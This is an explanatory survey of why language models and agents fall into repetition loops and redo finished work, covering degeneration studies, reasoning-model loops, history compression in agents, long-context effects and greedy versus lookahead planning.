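In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), researchers had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the model's passages were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of human-written ones.

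Sampling from the model's full distribution reduced the share of repetitive passages to 0.22%, but the text was often incoherent because the model gives a little probability to each of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and together these come up fairly often. As a compromise, Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p or nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* at 0.95, 0.36% of passages were repetitive. They also noticed that a phrase usually became more probable each time it was repeated, even if its words were random.

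Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this self-reinforcement. They gave a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities rose with further copies, then levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences to which the model initially assigned a high probability, the kind that greedy decoding produces.

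Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to copy. Once "I love oranges" is in the context, the next "I love" makes "oranges" more likely. Copying is useful when a document keeps mentioning the same person or city, but the model can also copy whole sentences. In the Wikipedia text used for training, people immediately repeat a whole sentence only about 0.02% of the time, so the model can't have learned to repeat sentences simply by imitating examples.

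### What faded and what came back

Later training made ordinary replies less repetitive. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found that 47.79% of the word pairs in text that Llama 2 7B generated with greedy decoding repeated an earlier pair. After further training on a standard set of instructions and responses, this fell to 15.08%. The content of that set mattered more than its format. When they instead used instruction data built from Wikipedia, which contained about twice as much repetition, the rate was 54.10%, higher than before the training. Larger models repeated themselves less, but the improvement shrank beyond about 7 billion parameters, and a model with 66 billion still repeated itself a lot.

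Loops became a problem again with reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 arithmetic and logic problems that tend to cause loops. This table shows how often models repeated whole sentences in a loop, at a temperature of 0.6 and with a mild penalty on repeated tokens.

| Model family | Without long reasoning | Trained for long reasoning |
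|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.7% | 10.4% |

These problems are unusually prone to loops. On a 2025 mathematics competition, none of the models looped on more than 10% of problems. The best closed models of 2025 also did much better on the loop-prone set. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated sentences in only 0.29% of their responses. Loops of digits in long calculations were more common, at 4–5% for these two models, and affected models with and without reasoning training.

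A model can stall well before its wording repeats. Duan and colleagues found that a model's internal states often started cycling while its sentences still differed. A detector based on those states caught 64–86% of sentence loops before the exact repetition, typically about 40 sentences ahead, depending on the model and settings. It also raised false alarms on at least 24% of normal responses. A search for repeated text would therefore find many loops late and miss a model that keeps rephrasing the same idea.

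Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more useful. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B wrote long reasoning and repeated itself most on the tasks where it performed worst.

### Students loop more than their teachers

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) gives the most detailed explanation of how these loops start. Pipis, Garg and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no penalty on repetition. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 consecutive items of text (a 30-gram) at least 20 times. They used this strict test because when they looked for runs of 10 that appeared at least 10 times, nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as a long formula that the model needed repeatedly.

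Several of the models were distilled, meaning they were trained as "students" on reasoning written by a larger model, the teacher. With greedy decoding, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, a 7B student of the same teacher looped in 10%, and the teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%. Because the students had learned from text that rarely looped, Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning, meaning differences between the teacher's probabilities and the student's.

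Under greedy decoding, most models also looped significantly more on their five hardest problems than on their five easiest. Two versions of Phi-4 were exceptions. They often solved an easy problem and then got stuck repeating that they would give the answer in plain text. One version had received some additional reinforcement learning but looped about as often as the other (45% against 43%).

Duan and colleagues, by contrast, report no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. But their tasks and settings were different, and their results combine sentence loops with digit loops. In their figures, sentence loops were less common in larger models, both among the distilled Qwen models and among the Qwen3 models. They are still right that distillation doesn't always cause loops, since one distilled 8B model had fewer sentence loops than the ordinary Qwen3 model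 of the same size.

### A hard step next to an easy one

Some steps in a piece of reasoning advance the solution, while others go back to earlier material, such as by restating the question or starting again. Going back is often reasonable, and good reasoning text includes plenty of it. It is also easier to learn than advancing, because the material is already in the context. Pipis and colleagues prove a result about learners that can imitate going back but can't work out which useful step to take.

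Suppose there are *n* equally common situations, each with its own useful step. In every situation, the training text takes the useful step with probability 1 − p and an easy return with probability *p*. The learner can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Let q(0) be its probability for the return and q(1) to q(n) its probabilities for the useful steps. Its average loss is

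L = −p log q(0) − ((1 − p)/n) Σ(i = 1 to n) log q(i)

Two steps give the probabilities that minimise this loss:

1. Hold q(0) fixed and divide the remaining probability, 1 − q(0), among the useful steps. An equal division is best, because moving a little probability from a larger share to a smaller one raises the smaller one's logarithm by more than it lowers the larger one's. Each useful step therefore gets (1 − q(0))/n.
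2. Apart from a constant, the loss is now −p log q(0) − (1 − p) log(1 − q(0)). Its slope is −p/q(0) + (1 − p)/(1 − q(0)), which is zero only when q(0) = p.

So the learner gives the return its true probability, *p*, and each useful step (1 − p)/n.

Suppose that in the training text, the useful step is taken with probability 0.7 and a return with probability 0.3. A learner that can't tell which of five candidates is the useful step gives each of them 0.7/5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding picks the single most likely option, which is the return at 0.3, even though the five candidates have a combined probability of 0.7. If the probabilities are the same on every visit, it keeps returning forever. If the learner could identify the useful step, it would give that step 0.7, and greedy decoding would always move forward.

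Whether the model loops depends on how many useful steps it confuses. If it confuses two, each gets a probability of 0.35, and greedy decoding picks one of them instead of going back. If it confuses three, each gets only about 0.23, which is less than the probability of going back, so the model loops. This can happen even if going back is never more likely than moving on in the training text.

### The random-walk experiment

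A real model can use everything earlier in its context, so it might avoid this trap by detecting that it has been going back and forth. To test this, Pipis and colleagues adapted the star-graph puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan used to study next-token training. They added a start node connected to the centre and replaced the direct path to the goal with a random walk. At each node, the walk moves one step toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard decision is which arm to take from the centre.

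They trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on 2 million of these walks. Their software had mishandled padding, the filler that makes training examples equally long, so they retrained the small models and published corrected results in October 2026. Their main conclusions didn't change.

On graphs with five longer arms, the model often moved back and forth between the start and the centre under greedy decoding. It reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, compared with the 20% it would get by picking an arm at random. On graphs with shorter arms, where the right arm is easier to work out, the same model reached the goal nearly every time without looping.

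Small models can have trouble with the easier graphs too. In a separate test on graphs with shorter arms, the full 12-layer model never looped under greedy decoding. A 2-layer model returned from the centre to the start about 10 times per test, and a 1-layer model about 53 times. This difficulty is a plausible reason why smaller reasoning models loop more than larger ones in the same family.

### Errors that persist from one visit to the next

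Loops can also form when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the experiment, each training walk followed a random arm to the end and returned to the centre if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each of five arms a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but it gave some arms slightly higher probabilities, and these tended to be the same arms each time it returned to the centre.

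That small bias was enough to cause loops, because greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, even when it is only slightly more likely than the others. The model visited its most-used arm an average of 11.84 times per test and reached the goal in only 44.43% of tests.

Self-conditioning doesn't fully explain this. The model's context included its earlier choices, but its preference for an arm didn't depend entirely on having already taken it. The researchers looked at the model's second choice, which greedy decoding never takes. It was the same on 60.29% of consecutive visits, compared with 80.46% for the top choice. If the errors were unrelated from one visit to the next, we would expect a match only about one time in five.

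A small change to the training walks removed these loops. When the probability of each visited arm was lowered by 0.1 and the difference was shared among the untried arms, the model never repeated an arm under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

### Why loops are hard to leave

In real reasoning, as in the older experiments, models become more confident as they repeat themselves. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by training a model on data in which 0.1% of the examples were walks that went back and forth only between the start and the centre. The model's probability of returning to the start rose toward 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed around 0.3 or drifted down.

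Even a perfect predictor would behave this way. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the centre and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping example always does. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds that the text is a looping example by almost five. Only one example in a thousand loops, but after six round trips the odds are about 12 to 1 that the text is one of them.

The looping examples harmed the model most when it was already prone to loops. At a temperature of 0.2, they increased the average number of returns to the start from 6.16 to 33.52 and cut the model's success rate from 19.83% to 9.95%. For loops caused by persistent preferences between arms, 1% of looping examples produced a similar rise in confidence. The model's average probability for its most-used arm then rose from 0.209 on the first visit to 0.797 on the tenth.

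The sampling method can make a likely repetition certain. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that top-p sampling with *p* at 0.9 leaves only one choice when a token has a probability of at least 0.9. If a model repeating a 20-token sentence gives each token a probability of 0.999, it has about a 98% chance of completing each further copy under unrestricted sampling, so it would write about 50 more on average before leaving the loop. With top-p sampling at 0.9, it would never leave.

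Chen and Wang repeated test sentences up to 200 times in the contexts of 11 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the models could not stop repeating between 71% and 100% of the sentences and other repeated passages during the last ten copies. This happened with none of the passages under unrestricted sampling. The models also looped more in structured text, such as lists and data records, than in prose. Under default settings, Qwen3-4B's looping rate was 21% in structured text and 0% in prose. This is a concern for agents because their tool calls are structured text.

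### What higher temperature can fix

Raising the temperature narrows the gap between probable and less probable options. In the example above, the learner gives the return 0.3 and each of five useful steps 0.14. These are its chances at each visit to the centre:

| Temperature | Chance of going back | Chance of the right arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
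| 1 | 30% | 14% |

A higher temperature gets the learner out of the loop sooner, but at any temperature it has only a one-in-five chance of taking the right arm when it leaves. In the random-walk experiment, the model's success rate likewise rose only to about 20%.

Pipis and colleagues then gave the model a way to recover from a wrong choice. In the new training walks, the centre led back to the start 30% of the time, to the right arm 50% and to a wrong arm 20%, and a walk that reached the wrong end started again. At temperature 1, the model now reached the goal in 72.25% of tests. But its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, because it was finding by trial and error what a perfect learner would usually choose straight away.

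Temperature works much better when the model's probabilities are already nearly right. When the model had only slight preferences between equally good arms, the randomness from sampling at temperature 1 was enough to raise the success rate to about 99%. The walks averaged 29.56 tokens, compared with 29.92 for a perfect learner.

Developers' advice is consistent with these results. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping, particularly on complex maths or reasoning. However, users can't always change the temperature. The setting has no effect on two of Google's models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite,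 according to a post on Vincent Schmalbach's website.

### From small graphs to real reasoning

The random-walk models are tiny by current standards, and each of their actions is a single token that names a node. In real reasoning, an action may take several sentences and isn't chosen from a fixed list. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of action don't correspond exactly, and that several causes of looping probably act at once.

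Their closest evidence from real reasoning comes from two responses by OpenThinker3-1.5B. In one, the model had to find the probability that the last of six two-letter words contained the letter G. It kept restating that the letters in each word were in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text off where the final loop began and had both this student model and its teacher continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a key insight, compared with only one of the student's. This fits the idea that the student had failed to learn the useful step, though the result comes from a single problem and depends on GPT-5's judgment.

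In the other response, the student reached a contradiction and kept repeating the reasoning that led to it. When the teacher took over at the contradiction, it corrected the mistake in all five greedy continuations. The student eventually got past the contradiction too, but then listed the same sums again and again. When the teacher took over at that point, all five of its greedy continuations fell into the same loop. A long stretch of circular reasoning in the context may therefore cause a model to loop even if it could have solved the problem from an earlier point.

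## Why do agents redo work they have already done?

Experiments show that agents sometimes redo finished work because they have lost the record of it, and sometimes because they have the record but don't use it. When researchers deleted the record of a small model's last completed tool call, the model made the call again about half the time, compared with 3% when the record was there. But the same model looped in 29% of runs with its full history in the context. Training it to avoid loops hardly changed how many tasks it completed, while larger models completed noticeably more.

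### The same search three times

These results come from *DeLoop*, an October 2026 study by researchers mainly at Google. *DeLoop* tested agents on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. In one task, an agent built on Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds an unvisited online server, and another marks a server as visited. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. After some useful work elsewhere, the agent ran the same search twice more and got the same server each time, because it hadn't yet marked that server as visited.

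The researchers' software detects loops by comparing each step with all earlier ones. If x(t) is the tool call at step *t*, including its arguments, together with its result, then step *t* is a looping action when

x(t) = x(i) for some earlier step i

Differences in spacing or argument order don't matter, so the second and third searches were looping actions. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping action. A run with one looping action counts as much as a run with twenty, so the rate doesn't measure how long agents stall.

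The definition excludes calls that are only similar to earlier ones. Similar calls were very common, but with the full history they appeared more often in successful runs than in failed ones, so many were probably reasonable exploration.

### What happens when software compresses the history

In the main experiments, the harness compressed the history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens. It kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and prompted the model itself to summarise the rest, including exact values, tool results and completed actions. Even so, Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose from 29.0% to 57.3%, and its success rate fell from 31.7% to 25.1%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the loop rate reached 64.7%.

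On tasks long enough to trigger compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a higher loop rate with summaries (61.9%) than without (33.1%). The paper also reports a larger, 2.9-fold increase, but that compares these longer tasks with all uncompressed runs, including short ones that offer few chances to loop. Llama-3.1-8B, however, looped in about 44% of runs with or without compression.

To test whether the missing record was responsible, the researchers took 300 moments after compression when Qwen3-8B was about to act. They made two versions of each context, one with the agent's most recent completed call and its result and one without them, and sampled the next action eight times from each. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

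In the second version, repeating the call was often reasonable because nothing in the context showed that the agent had already made it. The test shows that losing the record of a call is enough to cause repeated work, even if the model's judgment is no worse.

Yet in 25.2% of the compressed runs, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. This is compatible with the 3.3% figure because that figure describes a single decision about one recent call. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of looping at each of 12 steps, it would loop at least once in about a third of runs. In another 32.1% of compressed runs, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. Since 25.2% is close to the loop rate with the full history, most of the extra loops under compression seem to come from this second group.

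A summary can prevent a repeated call if it includes the earlier call and its result. In another test, at points where the agent had looped, a one-line statement of both prevented repeats nearly as well as the original record. But asking the model to keep explicit records didn't solve the problem in full runs. The loop rate was 52.0% with summaries that listed every executed call, and 62.7% with a ledger of actions already tried. The model may have written poor ledgers, or failed to use good ones.

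### When shorter histories hurt and when they help

Compression can cause repeated work even when the agent can look up everything it has lost. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, using MiniMax-M3 in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps whose data the agent can request again at any time. At 590 points where the harness compressed the history, they restored the same app state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, either from the uncompressed recent history or from the summary. At the first step, using the summary led to about one extra blocked or failed action in every nine continuations. Repeated calls also increased, especially from the second step onward.

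Deleting the oldest text worked as well as summarising it, or slightly better, except at the tightest token limit, where the success rate was 72.8% with summaries and 42.2% with deletion. Min and colleagues suggest that an agent can tell where it is in a task from the exact sequence of recent steps, and that a summary can make this less clear. They also sampled the agent's next action just before the end of runs. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the agent stopped in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary and 66.6% when it had the full history. An agent that doesn't recognise that it has finished may repeat completed work. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the effect of missing information from the agent's failure to use what the summary contained.

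Part of the harm is lower reliability. The agent sometimes failed tasks it had previously solved every time, and *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports the same pattern.

Agents can repeat work when they lose nearly all of their record of it. *T1* (2026) reports that a settings mismatch during the training of another agent caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail, leaving the agents with only a short fragment of their history. They repeated completed work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. The training software kept collecting runs and rewards, so no crash revealed the fault. A penalty on long runs would have discouraged the extra turns without restoring the information the agents were missing.

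Shorter histories can also help. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, gave four large open models difficult questions to research on the web or in a collection of documents. As failed searches accumulated, the models increasingly gave up or submitted wrong answers that they had expressed doubts about, long before they ran out of context. Here are the results for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, with a limit of 100 turns:

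| Outcome | Full history | Summaries of older history |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 33.8% | 49.0% |
| Gave up or gave a doubtful wrong answer | 58.2% | 1.4% |
| Reached a limit without answering | 0.0% | 41.6% |
| Average tool calls | 27.7 | 62.8 |

Compression turned many early stops into longer searches. Some of these found the answer, but many continued to the limit, and the totals don't show how many of those had stalled. Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching, while leaving its history unchanged, only reduced the rate at which it gave up or answered doubtfully from 58.2% to 57.8%. This suggests that the failed attempts in the context were discouraging further search, a reaction that resembles self-conditioning.

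The difference from CodeGym may come from what the history contains. An agent can often forget the details of an unsuccessful web search without harm, but it will miscount servers if it forgets which ones it has visited. Xia and colleagues also waited until the history reached 32,000 tokens on BrowseComp, about eight times the limit in the CodeGym experiments.

### Are loops a cause of failure or a symptom?

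Runs with loops fail more often. With compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs on CodeGym and 12% of the others, while Qwen3-8B failed 85% and 68%. But the loops may not cause the failures. Harder tasks take more steps, which gives agents more chances to loop, and an agent that doesn't know how to continue is likely both to loop and to fail. To test whether loops are the cause, researchers have to prevent them and see whether success rates improve.

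*DeLoop* does this by training a model on its own runs. Each training example contains the history just before a looping action and two next actions. The rejected action is the repeat, and the preferred one is the first later action in the same run that isn't a loop and differs from the repeated call. In the server task, the model learned to prefer marking the server as visited over searching again. The method doesn't require labels for whether a run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 examples for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

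Training minimises a standard loss called direct preference optimisation:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(a⁺|x) / π₀(a⁺|x) ) − log( π(a⁻|x) / π₀(a⁻|x) ) ] )

Here *x* is the history, a⁺ the preferred action and a⁻ the repeat. π is an action's probability under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and β is a constant, 0.05 in these experiments. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours a⁺ over a⁻ more strongly than the original model did. The contrast between the two actions matters, because when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only to imitate the preferred actions, its loop rate was still 37.7%.

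In this table, the trained models worked with the same summaries as the untrained ones.

| Model | Loops, full history | Loops, summaries | Loops, summaries and training | Success, full history | Success, summaries | Success, summaries and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 31.7% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 12.3% | 54.0% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
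| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.5% | 17.8% | 19.4% |

If loops caused the entire difference in failure rates between looping and loop-free runs, which was 17 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, cutting that model's loop rate by 51 points should have raised its success rate by about 9 points. It rose by less than 1. For Qwen3-14B, the difference was 23 points and the loop rate fell by 31, so the expected gain was about 7 points, almost exactly what happened. These results suggest that loops matter more when the model can do the next step, but the match for Qwen3-14B doesn't prove that loops caused the failures, because training may have changed more than the loops.

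Qwen3-8B mostly learned to stop sooner. Its average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5. The researchers took 250 points where the untrained agent had looped and let the trained and untrained models each choose one action. The trained model submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% before training, but it was no more likely to choose the action that had originally ended the loop. On the 164 tasks where the trained agent answered within four steps on average, it succeeded in 30.1% of its runs. The untrained agent succeeded just as often but took 13 steps instead of 2.7, so its extra steps did not improve its success rate.

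A low loop rate can be misleading, because an agent that takes few steps has few chances to repeat itself. Training Qwen3-8B with a higher learning rate reduced its loop rate to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

The researchers also tried a simple software fix that blocked any repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. The loop rate among calls that ran fell to 5.7%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.3%. The agent still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as before. In the server task, blocking the repeated search wouldn't have supplied the missing step of marking the server as visited. Each blocked call also still used a turn, so this test doesn't measure how much wasted turns affect success.

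With the larger models, loops look more like a cause of failure. Training recovered most of the success that Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B had lost to compression. It also raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 46.3% to 51.3% when the full history was available. But in harder environments, fewer loops didn't help Qwen3-8B. After training on a wider mix of tasks, its loop rate in AppWorld fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, while its success rate went from 7.0% to 5.8%. A model that can't find a useful action will probably fail whether or not it repeats itself.

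### Does a long context hurt by itself?

A limit of 4,096 tokens is very low for an agent, and the Gemini tests used an even lower one of 1,400. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next used an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a coding benchmark. We therefore can't use the CodeGym loop rates to estimate how often such agents repeat work. Harnesses with larger limits can keep the original record for longer, but the model then has to use it with far more text around it.

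In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that a model can have difficulty using facts in a long input even when it can find them. They took short problems and inserted irrelevant text between the facts at the beginning and the question at the end. In a separate test with about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the facts and the question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, as well as it could with short inputs. But its accuracy in answering the problems dropped by 24.2%.

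In one example problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 equals x2 + 46. The model answered correctly when the prompt was short. With 25,000 spaces inserted, it correctly wrote that x2 was 100. Its writing stayed fluent, but three steps later it said that it didn't know x2 and couldn't solve the problem.

The researchers then blocked the model from reading any of the filler, so it could use only the facts and the question, which remained thousands of positions apart. Llama's accuracy at adding three listed numbers still fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 hidden tokens, so distraction can't explain the whole effect. Du and colleagues suggest that models learn a bias about position during training. One remedy was to have the model recite the relevant facts, then solve the problem from a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school maths problems from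 35.5% to 66.7%.

Larger models held up better. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths but none on adding numbers, and Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on the maths. The researchers didn't test whether these closed models could recite the facts, so their results don't separate finding information from using it.

Qwen3-8B, the model that looped on CodeGym, was also better at finding information in its context than at using it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), it found a fact at a fixed position every time in contexts of up to 28,000 tokens, but its accuracy at following a variable through six steps had fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. Each length had only 30 trials, but the difference is large.

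Reasoning may make the problem worse. *RecaLLM* (2026) found that models retrieved information from their context much less accurately after working through a maths problem than when asked for it directly. Even when given the correct label and the words leading up to the value, the models often made up the value. The researchers suspect that related text from the reasoning interferes with copying. Agents usually reason before they act, so this could partly explain why they overlook a record of completed work.

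Agents make similar mistakes with tool results. In an example from *LOCA-bench* (2026), an agent correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Agents also missed explicit instructions more often as the context grew, much like the forgotten conditions in HORIZON. *Beyond Memory* (2026) tested agents on the same benchmark and found that success generally declined as the context grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The success rate of an agent that kept an explicit account of the current situation and unmet requirements stayed roughly steady from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens, ending at least 10 points above the best alternative. This result is more encouraging than the one for ledgers on CodeGym, perhaps because the software also checked the account for consistency and monitored progress.

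There is less direct evidence that length itself causes loops. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report describes an agent playing Pokémon that tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google calls this anecdotal. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, cites a 2025 study in which web agents' success fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the researchers embedded the same tasks in longer histories. The agents mostly lost track of their goal or got stuck in loops, although the relevant information was still in the context.

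Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that performance declines with the number of steps, not the length of the context. Nine models, including older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, carried out sequences of up to 32 operations, such as updating account balances. Shortening the history made performance deteriorate faster. Each time the number of steps doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.69 with a shortened history and by 0.44 with the full one. But the shortened history left out the model's earlier work, and even the full history wasn't very long, because the operations were few and brief. The result is therefore stronger evidence that agents need a record of their earlier work than that long contexts are harmless.

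Newer models have nearly solved finding information in long texts, at least on standard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 96.3% on picking out the right one of eight similar items in texts of roughly 500,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks that require combining information still get harder with length. On a test of tracing connections through a large graph, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to Anthropic figures quoted by the website Agentpedia. The older Opus 4.8 dropped from 85.9 to 68.1. Neither test measures whether an agent avoids repeating its own work.

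Developers are also changing what information agents keep. OpenAI acknowledges that repeated summaries can omit details such as why a fix failed. Its coding software now has an experimental option for Astra to keep notes and search its earlier contexts. But notes can prevent repeated work only if the agent writes down what it has tried. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used its notepad mainly for plans. Only 9.0% of its entries contained words such as "tried", "failed" or "already", though it may have had little reason to record past actions because it could still see its last eight.

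## Do language models plan ahead or choose one step at a time?

An agent with a complete record of its work can still stall if it keeps choosing whatever looks best at that moment. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that reason step by step choose this way, and that this is why they fail on long tasks. Its experiments show that a small model chooses better when software first simulates the results of its actions, but they don't show that models in general can't plan. Other researchers have found models planning ahead within a line of verse, and the best reasoning models can write correct plans of hundreds of steps for puzzles with fixed rules. There is much less evidence that an agent keeps following a plan as new results arrive.

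### When the best-looking action leads nowhere

Wang and colleagues describe an agent as a rule that scores every available action and takes the one with the highest score. If u(s, a) is the score of action *a* in situation *s*, the agent chooses

a* = argmax(a) u(s, a)

They call this a greedy policy. It goes wrong when the score reflects only how good the next step looks. Suppose the agent with the broken sales export has two actions left, and its tests have just failed because the test database isn't running.

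| First action | Score | Second action | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests again | 0.8 | Read the same error | 0 |
| Read the setup notes | 0.2 | Start the database | 10 |

Neither first action earns a reward by itself. The greedy agent runs the tests again because 0.8 is more than 0.2, and it ends with no reward. An agent that added up the rewards along each branch would compare 0 + 0 with 0 + 10 and read the notes.

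The paper uses small trees like this one to prove three propositions:

- If a greedy agent's score prefers one action to another, there is a task in which the agent earns nothing while the best possible agent earns as much as you like.
- Beam search, which keeps several partial sequences and ranks them by their total score, doesn't solve the problem. If it keeps eight sequences, nine useless first actions with high scores are enough to push out the good one.
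- In some tasks where every agent of these kinds earns nothing, an agent that simulates one step beyond each action finds the best sequence.

These are worst cases, and lookahead has a worst case too. The paper also proves that an agent which counts only the next *k* rewards in a task of *H* steps can lose at least

R · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that looks three rewards ahead in a 100-step task could miss 24 of these rewards, each just beyond its view.

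### Early traps in a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues tested the argument on questions about a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent moves from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a route to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain its failures. They used Llama 3.1 8B throughout and changed only the method of choosing moves.

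They also identified "traps", first moves that score among the highest but have much worse prospects than some alternative, for example because they make the answer unreachable. The first three columns of results below are averages over three question sets. The last column gives accuracy on the CWQ set, using one of the paper's two agent frameworks.

| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error | Correct on CWQ |
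|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 46.9% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 51.3% |
| Two-move lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 52.7% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 58.1% |

In a further test, the researchers chose the first move themselves. The methods performed equally well after a correct first move, and all of them failed after a trap. The researchers conclude that early short-sighted choices are the main cause of failure. But most of these questions take only one to four moves, so the first move is a large part of the task, much as it was in the star graphs. The failures after a trap are also unsurprising, because the researchers had picked traps that were unlikely to lead to success.

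FLARE is the paper's own method. Before each move, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions.
2. The software simulates 16 sequences of up to three moves.
3. A language model compares the sequences and scores each one as a whole.
4. The software averages the scores of all the sequences that pass through each action, then takes the first action with the highest average.

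It then repeats the process from the new situation, so it never commits to more than one move. To decide which branch to explore next, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √( log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) )

Q is the action's average score so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the situation, N(s, a) is the number of times the software has tried the action there, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours actions the software has rarely tried.

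With FLARE, Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.1% on CWQ, about the same as the much stronger GPT-4o choosing one step at a time (58.2%). On WebQSP, it scored 85.6% against GPT-4o's 78.3%. However, FLARE needs a way to try actions without consequences. That is easy in a graph, but an agent can't find out how a customer will answer an email without sending it.

Lookahead also didn't eliminate stalls. The researchers read 50 failed runs for each method and question set. Short-sighted first choices were the main type of failure for single-step choice and beam search, while loops and early stops made up a larger share of FLARE's failures. Because these are shares of failures, loops may not have become more common overall.

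### What the theorems leave out

The first proposition holds because its proof takes the score as given and then puts the reward behind the action with the lower score. A trained model's preferences aren't fixed like this, because the model reads about the task before it chooses. If its score for each action equalled the total reward it could earn after taking that action, the greedy choice would always be the best one. The perfect next-token predictor that Blondel and colleagues described would have similar scores.

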